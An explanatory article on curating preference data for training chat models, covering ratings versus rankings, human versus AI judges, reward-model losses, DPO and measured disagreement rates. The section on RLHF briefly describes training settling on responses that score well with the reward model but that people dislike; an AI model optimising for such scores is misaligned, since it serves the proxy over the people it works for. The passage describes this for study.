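# Curating preference data that mixes human and AI labels, ratings and rankings

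## How preference labels are collected and used in training

A preference label is a judgment of how good one language-model response is, or of which of two responses is better. Preference data are collections of these labels. Developers train chat assistants on preference data because nobody can write a formula that scores every possible answer to every request, but people, and now language models, can usually tell a better answer from a worse one.

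Preference labels differ in source and format. The source may be one person, a group of annotators or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to give preference labels. The format, or feedback protocol, is usually a rating or a ranking. A rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. A ranking is a choice between two or more responses to the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. Training sets can combine several sources and both formats, and their labels often contradict each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same pairs of responses disagreed about 60% of the time. How a data team should handle these contradictions depends on how the labels were produced and how training uses them.

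### From labels to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe it in three stages. First, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good example answers. Second, they ask people to compare pairs of the model's responses and fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a given prompt and response. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its responses earn higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The reward model is only an estimate, so without the penalty, training can settle on responses that score well but that people dislike, such as very long or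 repetitive ones.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. A language model generates n responses, the reward model scores them all, and the top one is kept. Bansal and colleagues used this method with n set to 64.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same pipeline but replaces the human labellers with an AI judge. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles, and developers fine-tune on the rewrites. An AI judge then picks the better of two new responses, and developers train the reward model on those picks. As Liu and colleagues describe it in statistical terms, the AI judge's probability of choosing a response is substituted for the human probability, so any gap between the two affects everything trained afterwards.

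### One pair, four kinds of label

Take the prompt "Why do onions make people cry?" and two responses. Response A is one sentence, which says that cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes. Response B is a paragraph on how the damaged cells produce the gas, with a tip about chilling the onion first. A person and an AI judge each rate the two responses separately from 1 to 7, and then see them together and choose. Two sources times two protocols gives four kinds of label. Suppose they come out like this (the numbers are invented):

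| Source | Rating of A | Rating of B | What the ratings imply | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7 | 6 | A better | B better |
| AI judge | 5 | 5 | equal | B better |

Even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with A alone but think it thin when comparing it with B.

Bansal and colleagues collected all four kinds of label on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the cheap model behind ChatGPT, supplied 24,600 ratings and 46,500 rankings. Crowdworkers supplied 4,000 ratings and 2,000 rankings on a subset. The crowdworkers and the model received the same guidelines for weighing accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

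AI judges tend to favour a response for its position, first or second, so the researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo every pair twice, once in each order. The prompt allowed it only to choose one response or the other, and the researchers recorded "equal" if the choice flipped with the order. Every AI "equal" in the ranking data therefore records a flip, not a judgment that the two responses were equally good. Crowdworkers could choose "equal" directly, so the label means different things in the human and AI data, which matters a good deal for anyone who later merges them.

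Rankings can also be graded. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives a five-point comparison scale on which 1 means A is much better, 3 means a tie and 5 means B is much better. Some early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. These scales store a ranking as a single integer, so a column of numbers from 1 to 5 may hold ratings of one response or comparisons of two, and only the documentation can show which.

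### Turning ratings into rankings

To compare ratings with rankings, or to train on both together as pairs, a team has to convert the ratings into rankings. The response with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings make a tie. Rankings can't be converted cleanly into ratings, because a choice of B over A is compatible with ratings of 7 for B and 6 for A, but also with 2 for B and 1 for A.

Converting ratings into preference pairs discards the size of the gap, so a pair rated 7 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 5 and 4. It also discards the level, so the better of two bad answers gets the same label as the better of two good ones. One example is UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by AI. According to Lambert, its builders and those of derivative datasets paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If four responses are rated 5, 4, 4 and 2,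 the pair may be 5 and 4 or 5 and 2, and the label is the same either way.

Equal scores lose more data. In the data that Bansal and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings were equal for 57.4% of pairs, and people's ratings were equal for 40.8%. The model gave most responses a 5 or a 6, which leaves little room for differences. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to whole-number scores. An AI judge assigns a probability to every score on the scale, but the recorded score omits most of that information. Suppose the judge puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 for one response, and 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 3 for another. If the team keeps the most likely score, both responses get a 4, although their averages are 4.4 and 3.9. A team with access to the probabilities can avoid some of these ties.

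Sources also use the rating scale differently. The crowdworkers gave a perfect 7 to a large share of responses, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it to fewer than 5%. If a person gives response A a 7 and an AI judge gives response B a 6, that is therefore poor evidence that A is better. The same problem can arise between a strict and a generous person. Ratings can be safely converted into rankings only when one source, and preferably one annotator, has scored both responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also a very old judge by now, and Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, dates reliable AI judging to the GPT-4 generation that followed. The percentages will be different for current models, but each judge still needs its own check.

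### What training does with a rating and with a pair

A reward model can learn from ratings directly, by regression. Bansal and colleagues first rescaled each rating to lie between 0 and 1, and then minimised the squared error

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \text{average of } \big[\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\big]^2$$

over all rated responses. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $a'$ the rescaled rating and $f(x,y)$ the number that the reward model puts out. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the output and the rating are comparable. With the simplest rescaling, which subtracts 1 and divides by 6, the person's 6 for response B becomes 0.83. If the reward model's output for B is 1.0, the sigmoid gives 0.73, and the squared error is about 0.01.

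Rankings need a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The symbol $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

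$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\,\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs. If B won and the reward model scores B at 1.5 and A at 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Had the label named A as the winner, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31.

Liu and colleagues stress that pairwise data can determine only the differences between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same results as 1.5 and 0.5. A reward model trained on pairs therefore has no fixed zero, and its score for a single response does not show whether that response is good. The regression loss, by contrast, ties scores to the scale of whoever gave the ratings.

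This form of the pairwise loss also cannot handle ties. Bansal and colleagues dropped every pair labeled "equal" before training on rankings, which removed nearly half of their AI comparisons.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but skips the reward model. It trains the language model itself to make the winning response more likely relative to the losing one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. In effect, a response's score is the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the model in training than under the frozen copy, and DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Liu and colleagues derive this from the same objective that RLHF pursues, reward minus a penalty for drift from the starting model. DPO requires much less machinery than RLHF, but it still needs a winner and a loser for every pair and still assumes that a single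 number per response can account for all the choices.

According to Lambert, rankings are the common training format, and teams often keep ratings only as metadata. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says pairs are popular because they are simple and fit statistical models of choice. Teams usually reduce even graded comparisons to a winner and a loser before training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that the grades contain much more signal than binary labels, and that the common ways of using the grades, such as requiring a wider score gap for a strong preference, are rules of thumb.

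### Reversals, tie conflicts and cycles

Two labels for the same pair of responses can conflict in two ways. In a reversal, the labels have opposite winners, as when the person in the onion example rated A higher and then chose B. In a tie conflict, one label has a winner and the other is a tie, as when the AI judge gave both responses a 5 and then chose B. The six possible comparisons among the four labels in the table give two reversals, three tie conflicts and one agreement.

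Published conflict rates often combine reversals and tie conflicts. Wang and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent whenever the score order and the direct comparison differ, including when only one of them is a tie, and the 60% figure from Bansal and colleagues uses the same rule. The distinction matters for pairwise training because a reversal produces two opposite training examples, while a tie conflict produces one example and one label that the standard loss cannot use.

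A preference cycle involves at least three responses. For example, a judge might prefer a detailed answer to a short one, the short one to a funny one, and the funny one to the detailed one. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because each response would need a higher score than the next all the way around the cycle. One person's rankings of separate pairs can form a cycle, but their ratings can't, because numbers have an order. Pooled labels can also form a cycle when every annotator is consistent, so a cycle in pooled data doesn't prove that anyone labelled badly. If one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

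*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures a judge's inconsistency as the smallest number of choices that would have to change to give a consistent order, with ties allowed. A simple three-way cycle needs one change. Wang and colleagues also count a milder pattern, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C. They attribute most of the inconsistency among their judges' comparisons to ties. This milder pattern need not be a mistake, since the gaps from A to B and from B to C may each be too small to notice while the gap from A to C is just large enough.

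### Why teams mix sources and formats

The most obvious reason to use AI labels is cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label less than one cent. In a small crowdsourced study, Bansal and colleagues paid $1,000 for 6,000 human labels, or about 17 cents each, compared with 0.6 cents for an AI rating and 1.3 cents for an AI ranking, which takes two queries. Even at 17 cents a label, they judged the human set too small to train on and too expensive to enlarge, so they trained only on the AI labels.

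The leading developers still buy human labels, even though AI labels are cheaper. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and more bias. Noise here means random label error, which is as likely to favour one kind of response as another. Bias means a source's systematic tendency to favour some feature, such as length, regardless of quality. The rule understates the bias in human labels. Lambert's chapter on preference data lists habits that human labels can pass on to models, including a preference for flattery and long answers. The rule still gives a reason to use both sources, since they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

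Ratings and rankings also complement each other. A rating shows whether a response is good, which helps developers find a model's weak spots, but it is hard to give for something like a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Choosing the better of two such poems is easier, though the choice does not show how much better it is.

Much of the mixing comes from reusing existing datasets. Human preference data are expensive to commission (Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks, as a smaller one), so new teams often turn to AI feedback or to data that others have released. HH-RLHF contains human choices between pairs of responses, meant for training a helpful and harmless assistant. PRISM recorded the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries to study how those preferences differ. UltraFeedback was built to get broad coverage cheaply from AI labels. If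 a team merges these three datasets, the labels will disagree partly because they were collected for different purposes.

Another drawback of public datasets is that they mostly contain responses from other models. According to Lambert, preference labels work best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one. A team that starts with old human labels therefore has good reason to mix in new labels on its own model's responses, and an AI judge is the cheapest source of these.

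## Studies that both rate and rank the same responses

To measure how often ratings and rankings contradict each other, researchers have to collect both on the same responses. Bansal and colleagues did this in 2023 and drew attention to the problem by finding a contradiction rate of about 60%. In later experiments, people's ratings and rankings agreed more often, while the contradiction rate for AI judges varied widely from one test to another.

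### What the 60% consists of

The comparison covered 42,000 pairs of Alpaca-7B responses labeled by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 500 pairs labeled by crowdworkers. The researchers checked whether each pair's converted ratings gave the same result as its ranking. For the human data, they combined the labels of three workers. The two tables below give the percentage of pairs with each combination of results, with agreements on the diagonal.

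GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| | Ratings: equal | Ratings: response 1 | Ratings: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: equal | 27.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 47.1 |
| Ranking: response 1 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 26.5 |
| Ranking: response 2 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 26.4 |
| Total | 57.4 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 100 |

Crowdworkers (some totals are off by 0.1 because of rounding):

| | Ratings: equal | Ratings: response 1 | Ratings: response 2 | Total |
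|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: equal | 13.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 30.9 |
| Ranking: response 1 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| Ranking: response 2 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 37.1 |
| Total | 40.8 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 100 |

The diagonals sum to 42.0% for the AI labels and 40.6% for the human labels, so the two formats gave conflicting results on 58.0% and 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction swaps these two rates.) Reversals make up only 8.9% of the AI pairs (4.5 + 4.4) and 14.2% of the human pairs (7.8 + 6.4). Most of the 60% disagreement comes from tie conflicts, which make up 49.1% of the AI pairs and 45.0% of the human pairs.

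The small share of reversals is weak evidence that the two formats agree, because a reversal is possible only when both formats have a winner. Both had one for 23.2% of the AI pairs and 41.5% of the human pairs. Among those pairs, the winners were opposite 38% of the time for AI and 34% for humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose that GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and rankings had nothing to do with each other, but each format kept its own totals. The expected agreement would be

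$$p_e = 0.574 \times 0.471 + 0.216 \times 0.265 + 0.210 \times 0.264 = 0.383$$

and kappa is the observed agreement above this level, as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.420 - 0.383}{1 - 0.383} \approx 0.06$$

For the crowdworkers, the expected agreement is 0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 0.330, and kappa is (0.406 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330), or about 0.11. Both kappas are close to zero. The AI agreement is partly an artefact, since 27.7 of its 42.0 points come from pairs where the AI rated the two responses equally and then chose a different one in each order.

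### How much of the disagreement comes from the format

Thirteen workers gave the human ratings and thirteen others gave the rankings, so the human table mixes the effect of changing the format with the effect of changing the people. The paper allows a rough estimate of the second effect. The researchers compared one worker's rankings with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the human table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so people using different formats agreed about as well as people using the same format. The comparison isn't exact, because the table combines three workers' labels on both sides, which should make them less noisy than one worker's labels. Even so, the format can explain much less of the disagreement than the 60% suggests.

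The disagreement rate hardly changed when Bansal and colleagues drew different sets of three workers or varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. It was somewhat lower for better judges. Ratings and rankings conflicted on 54% of pairs for a later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 50% for GPT-4, with a margin of error of about four points.

They also tried a third protocol, in which annotators saw two responses together but rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings, converted into winners and ties, disagreed with the separately collected ratings on 58% of 500 comparisons. Because the scale was the same, the researchers concluded that annotators attend to different qualities when another response is in view. Ratings may instead be so noisy that a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first nearly as often. The paper reports no such repeat, so the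 two explanations are hard to tell apart.

### Evaluation favours the matching format

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to 553 new instructions. People then compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people ranked the answers, Alpaca-7B without selection won 33.9% of the time. Selection by the ratings-trained model raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the rankings-trained model raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers, the gains were 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the rankings-trained one. With 553 instructions, that 0.7-point difference is far too small to separate the two models, so the rankings-trained model had a clear lead only when people ranked the answers.

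The pattern is more symmetrical when GPT-3.5-Turbo is the evaluator and the reward model is RoBERTa-Large, which is smaller. The table shows win rates against DaVinci-003. For the last column, the researchers converted ratings into pairs and trained with the pairwise loss, so it differs from the first column only in the labels.

| Evaluation format | Trained on rankings | Trained on ratings | Trained on ratings converted to pairs |
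|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 47.3% | 43.9% | 45.0% |
| Ratings | 42.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% |

Evaluation in either format, ratings or rankings, favours the model trained on that format, even when both models are trained with the same loss function. Fine-tuning Alpaca-7B on the selected responses produced differences in the same direction, but of only about one point.

This result is the study's best evidence that the two formats differ by more than noise. Random label errors largely cancel out over tens of thousands of labels, so two reward models trained on noisy versions of the same preferences should choose similar responses. The result also means that a data team can't fairly choose between a training set of ratings and one of rankings by using an evaluation in only one of those formats.

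### The same people in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people rate and rank responses. They used 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. The annotators were 33 graduate students in computer science, who had an hour of training but no fixed definition of quality. Each student rated responses from 1 to 5 and ranked the same responses in pairs, with an option for no preference. The students did the two tasks at different times and saw the items in a different order. Two students labelled each pair.

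When the researchers converted the ratings into winners and ties, the students' ratings matched their own rankings on 60% of pairs. Another 28% were tie conflicts, and the remaining 12% were reversals, where the two labels had opposite winners. The weighted kappa was 0.50. It penalises a reversal more than a tie conflict, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.06 and 0.11 above. If a reversal counts four times as much as a tie conflict, which is a common weighting, the tables from Bansal and colleagues give about 0.11 for the AI labels and 0.21 for the human ones, so the students were still far more consistent.

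Keeping the same annotators is an obvious reason for the improvement, but there were other differences. The crowdworkers used a seven-point scale and judged several outputs of one small model, which may often have been hard to tell apart. In HelpSteer2-Preference, another human-labeled dataset, ratings and rankings correlate at 0.90, so using both formats doesn't inevitably produce severe disagreement.

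Dsouza and Kovatchev also measured how well two different students agreed within one format:

| Labels compared | Same result | No reversal | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, both rating | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both ranking | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| One student, rating and ranking | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

Changing the format reduced agreement less than changing the person did. The researchers describe agreement between formats as weaker than agreement between students, but that is true only after they remove pairs on which two students disagreed widely. Removing those pairs necessarily raises agreement between students.

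The format did affect which pairs students disagreed on strongly, with an overlap of about a quarter between ranking and rating. This suggested that the formats might complement each other, so Dsouza and Kovatchev tried merging them. They put the two rankings of each pair and the two differences in ratings on one scale, from A much better to B much better, and treated them as four labels of the same preference. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two annotators.

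Merging the labels barely raised alpha, from 0.44 for the rankings alone to 0.45 for all four labels. Alpha fell from 0.72 to 0.55 on pairs where the original rankings had been close, and rose from −0.69 to −0.11 where they had been far apart. The researchers concluded that merging was about as useful as discarding the contested pairs.

That conclusion is stronger than the test allows, because merging the formats might have produced better labels even though it did not raise agreement. Alpha measures how well single labels agree, so adding more labels of similar quality leaves it flat, even if their average is more accurate. The changes in the two subsets are also expected, since adding any other labels will make pairs selected for disagreement look less extreme and pairs selected for agreement show less agreement. If all four labels measure the same thing, the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard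 estimate of the reliability of an average, gives 0.61 for two labels at an alpha of 0.44 and 0.77 for four labels at 0.45.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for developers' common assumption that rankings are more reliable than ratings. Rankings may be more reliable when experts judge visual or artistic quality. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of such judgments, each expert's order correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them. One reason may be that the experts used the rating scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Converting each person's ratings into winners, as Dsouza and Kovatchev did, removes much of this variation.

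### How newer AI judges compare

Several groups have since repeated the comparison with better judges. Wang and colleagues used 10,800 pairs of answers from many models. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing judges and one they had trained to be consistent across formats. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score and compare the responses in 7,000 pairs. The disagreement rates below include tie conflicts.

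| Judge | Test | Formats disagree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Bansal and colleagues | 58% |
| GPT-4 | Bansal and colleagues | 50% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wang and colleagues | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Wang and colleagues | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Wang and colleagues | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yang and colleagues | 47% |
| FairJudge-8B | Yang and colleagues | 34% |
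| GPT-5 | Landesberg | at least 56% |

The GPT-5 figure is a lower bound derived from the tie rates. GPT-5 rated both responses equally in 59.8% of pairs but judged only 3.9% of pairs to be ties when comparing the responses directly, so at least 55.9% of pairs were tie conflicts. Landesberg doesn't report how many of the remaining pairs were reversals.

The table does not reliably rank the judges, because the tests differed. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 58% of pairs in one test and 24% in another. The two tests used different responses, and may also have used different model versions and prompts. Wang and colleagues balanced their test set so that every score level was equally common, which produces many pairs with a large difference in quality. Bansal and colleagues paired up responses from a single weak model. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a team's own data,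 which the team has to measure itself.

Comparisons within one test are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings and rankings disagreed 30% of the time, and the rate was almost twice as high for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size and family. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge, but one small model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. FairJudge-8B earned a reward in training when its ranking matched the order of the reference scores. Its agreement between formats was 66%, up from 61% for the model it started from, so about a third of its judgments still conflicted. Yang and colleagues drew the test from the same data pipeline as the training set, which should, if anything, have helped.

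All of these judges are older than the ones a team would choose today, but the problem may persist in newer models. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that the scores Gemini 3.1 gave to spoken answers correlated with its direct choices at only 0.14.

### Why the formats disagree

The simplest explanation for disagreement between ratings and rankings is that the two responses are close in quality. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, when human ratings and rankings had the same winner, the two ratings were 1.58 points apart on average. When they had opposite winners, the gap was 1.28. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gaps were 1.22 and 1.12. Workers also agreed less with each other when ranking the inconsistent pairs. Random error would produce this pattern, since a small error can change the winner of a close pair. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues similarly that AI judges' contradictions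 and their disagreements with people both depend on how close the pairs are. It adds that close pairs often matter least for working out which responses are better overall.

An AI judge can contradict itself on a close pair even when the format stays the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers and had them compare each pair 50 times in shuffled order. On average, 13.6% of the choices for a pair went against the majority. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority winner in a quarter of the cases tested. The average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with one model and 0.36 with the other. With one rating and one ranking per pair, some contradictions between the two are inevitable even if both formats draw on the same preferences.

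Rating responses separately can cause its own errors, because the judge may apply different standards to each one. In an example from Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 judged two shortened versions of a sentence about manufacturers "all around the globe". Both left out that phrase, but the model scored one version 8, treating the omission as minor, and the other 6, treating it as the loss of an important detail. When it compared the two directly, it called them a tie.

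Coarse scales hide small differences in quality, which explains many of the tie conflicts. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 5-point scale with a 100-point one, GPT-4o's disagreement fell from 28.0% to 24.0%. Their full method, which also averages over the probabilities that the judge assigns to each score, lowered it to 22.6%. Four fifths of the disagreement remained, so coarse scales can't be the main cause in that test. A longer scale may also do little if the judge uses few of its values. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100.

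The formats may also direct attention to different qualities. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain their labels for 50 instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and both responses broke several of them. Two of the three people who ranked the responses preferred the longer one, and one of them called the other "kind of boring in comparison". Three different people rated each response, mostly by checking it against the rules, and the longer response got a 2 and the shorter one a 4. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people rate dense responses higher but favour accuracy when they rank. A handful of explanations from different people can't establish either pattern. Length did not decide the rankings overall, since preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words.

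### Preference reversal in psychology

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can reverse their preferences when the question changes form. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

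A common explanation is that people setting a price think first of the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. In a review, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argued that people often have no ready-made preference to report. They work one out during the task, and the way the question is put influences the result. If that is true of judgments about chatbot answers, there may be no single correct label when a rating and a ranking contradict each other.

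An experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee (1996) more closely resembles rating and ranking. People who saw just one used dictionary offered an average of $24 for an intact one with 10,000 entries, and $20 for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the larger one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000. The person in the onion example may have reversed for the same reason.

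Psychologists can tell these reversals from mistakes because the reversals run mostly in one direction. The tables from Bansal and colleagues can't show a direction, because "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary names. To find a systematic effect, a researcher has to sort the pairs by some feature of the responses or add the feature deliberately.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how style affects AI judges. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its facts. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the preferences when the judge compared the answers directly, but only 9% when it scored them separately. All four judges, from the Llama and Qwen families, followed this pattern. The reversals were not necessarily all errors,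 since a confident tone may be part of a good answer to an open-ended question. Still, the experiment shows that style influences these judges' rankings much more than their ratings, and random error can't account for that difference.

### Which format is right

Collecting both ratings and rankings of the same responses can show how often the two conflict. Choosing which label to keep requires an outside standard of quality, which two of the experiments have.

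Landesberg's data included a reference score for every response. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score although their reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared these responses directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Across the full set of pairs, its accuracy rose from 66% for the smallest differences in quality to 94% for the largest.

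Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to consider only whether a response followed instructions that a program can check, such as the number of paragraphs. In one test, both responses followed every instruction and differed only in style, so the correct result was a tie. The judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of these pairs but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when ranking them, although the prompt offered that option. In another test, the more assertive response broke one or two instructions. The two larger judges often chose it anyway when comparing the responses directly, while the accuracy of their scores hardly changed.

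The two results are compatible because a direct comparison is sensitive to small differences, whether or not they relate to quality. If a team kept the ranking whenever the ratings tied, it would be right about most of Landesberg's tied pairs and wrong about nearly all of the equally good pairs in the test by Tripathi and colleagues.

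## Studies that compare human and AI labels on the same responses

Most studies of whether AI labels can replace human ones measure how often the two agree, and compare that with how often people agree with each other. People often disagree, so this benchmark can be low. An AI judge can also meet it while making errors quite different from those people make, which matters a great deal when a team mixes the two sources.

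### How often people and AI judges agree

People agree least on matters of taste. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 among people who compared chatbot responses in the MultiPref dataset. For judgments of generated images, videos and speech, alpha was between 0.01 and 0.12, close to chance.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI judges. It had 21 judges choose the better response in 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets, nine of which have human labels. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people and eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare versions of a chatbot answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared.

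Other researchers have checked AI judges on narrower tasks. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared AI labels with the majority choice of three people on 400 pairs of replies in dementia care. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether each of 90 responses broke a stated rule. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used pairs of persuasive arguments, and *DSArena* (2026) used 500 comparisons between AI agents that analyse data.

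| Study | Task | People with people | AI with people | AI with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Better chat response | 62.1% (23 selected pairs) | 60% to 76% (best judge, by dataset) | 74.0% |
| Ai and colleagues | Better advert position, with ties | – | 44% to 50% | kappa about 0.4 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Better care reply, with ties | – | 81.3%, kappa 0.64 | – |
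| *EUDAIMONIA* | Rule broken or not | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | – |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | More persuasive argument | 56.0% | 72.0% | – |
| *DSArena* | Better data analysis | – | about two thirds | – |

The AI judge came closest to people on the rule-breaking task, where the question was concrete. That comparison is also fair because it compares the judge with individual annotators, and individual annotators with each other.

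The judge looks better than people in the comparison for persuasive arguments because people are compared with one another, while the judge is compared with a majority vote, which is easier to match than one person. If three people choose between two arguments and any two of them agree 56% of the time, each agrees with the panel's majority 78% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it. By that standard, a judge that agrees with the majority 72% of the time is slightly worse than a person.

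The figures for adverts are low partly because two versions of the same answer may be hard to tell apart. But people's choices contained a pattern that the leading models missed. After Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on part of the human labels, it matched 51% to 56% of the rest, more than any of the eight models did.

### The AI labels of Dsouza and Kovatchev

Dsouza and Kovatchev also collected AI labels for the 720 HH-RLHF pairs that their students had rated and ranked. They used models with at most 8 billion parameters and obtained labels in two ways.

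The first method uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model, instead of asking the model for a judgment. The response with the lower perplexity counts as preferred. The size of the gap gives the strength of the preference, and the smallest fifth of gaps count as "no preference". Labels from different models agreed closely, with a weighted kappa above 0.8 in four of the five pairings tested and 0.75 in the other. Two students who ranked the responses on the same five-step scale agreed less with each other, with a kappa of only 0.43. The models agreed moderately with the students on which response was better, but poorly on how much better it was. Larger models agreed with the students more.

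The high agreement between models is weak evidence that AI judges share opinions about quality, because three of the five pairings compared a model with its own instruction-tuned version, and all five compared the probabilities that models assign to texts. Agreement was lower, at 74%, among the newer, prompted judges that Cao and colleagues tested.

For the second method, the researchers prompted four instruction-tuned models to rate and rank the responses. These labels correlated only weakly with the human ones (0.20 to 0.25), and the smallest model's didn't correlate at all. Models this small are much weaker than the judges a team would use today, so the low correlation is little evidence about current judges. With the perplexity labels, the pairs the models disagreed on most overlapped by less than 7% with the pairs the students disagreed on most. A team therefore can't assume that disagreement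 between AI models will identify the pairs people disagree on.

### Why judges choose different winners

Cao and colleagues asked each judge 87 further questions about every pair, such as which response was clearer or more detailed. Even when two judges chose different winners, they gave the same answer to 85.9% of these questions. In one pair of home workout plans, 8 judges preferred the first plan and 11 the second, although all 19 found the second more specific. Seven people showed the same pattern, agreeing on 92.3% of questions about single qualities but on only 62.1% of overall choices.

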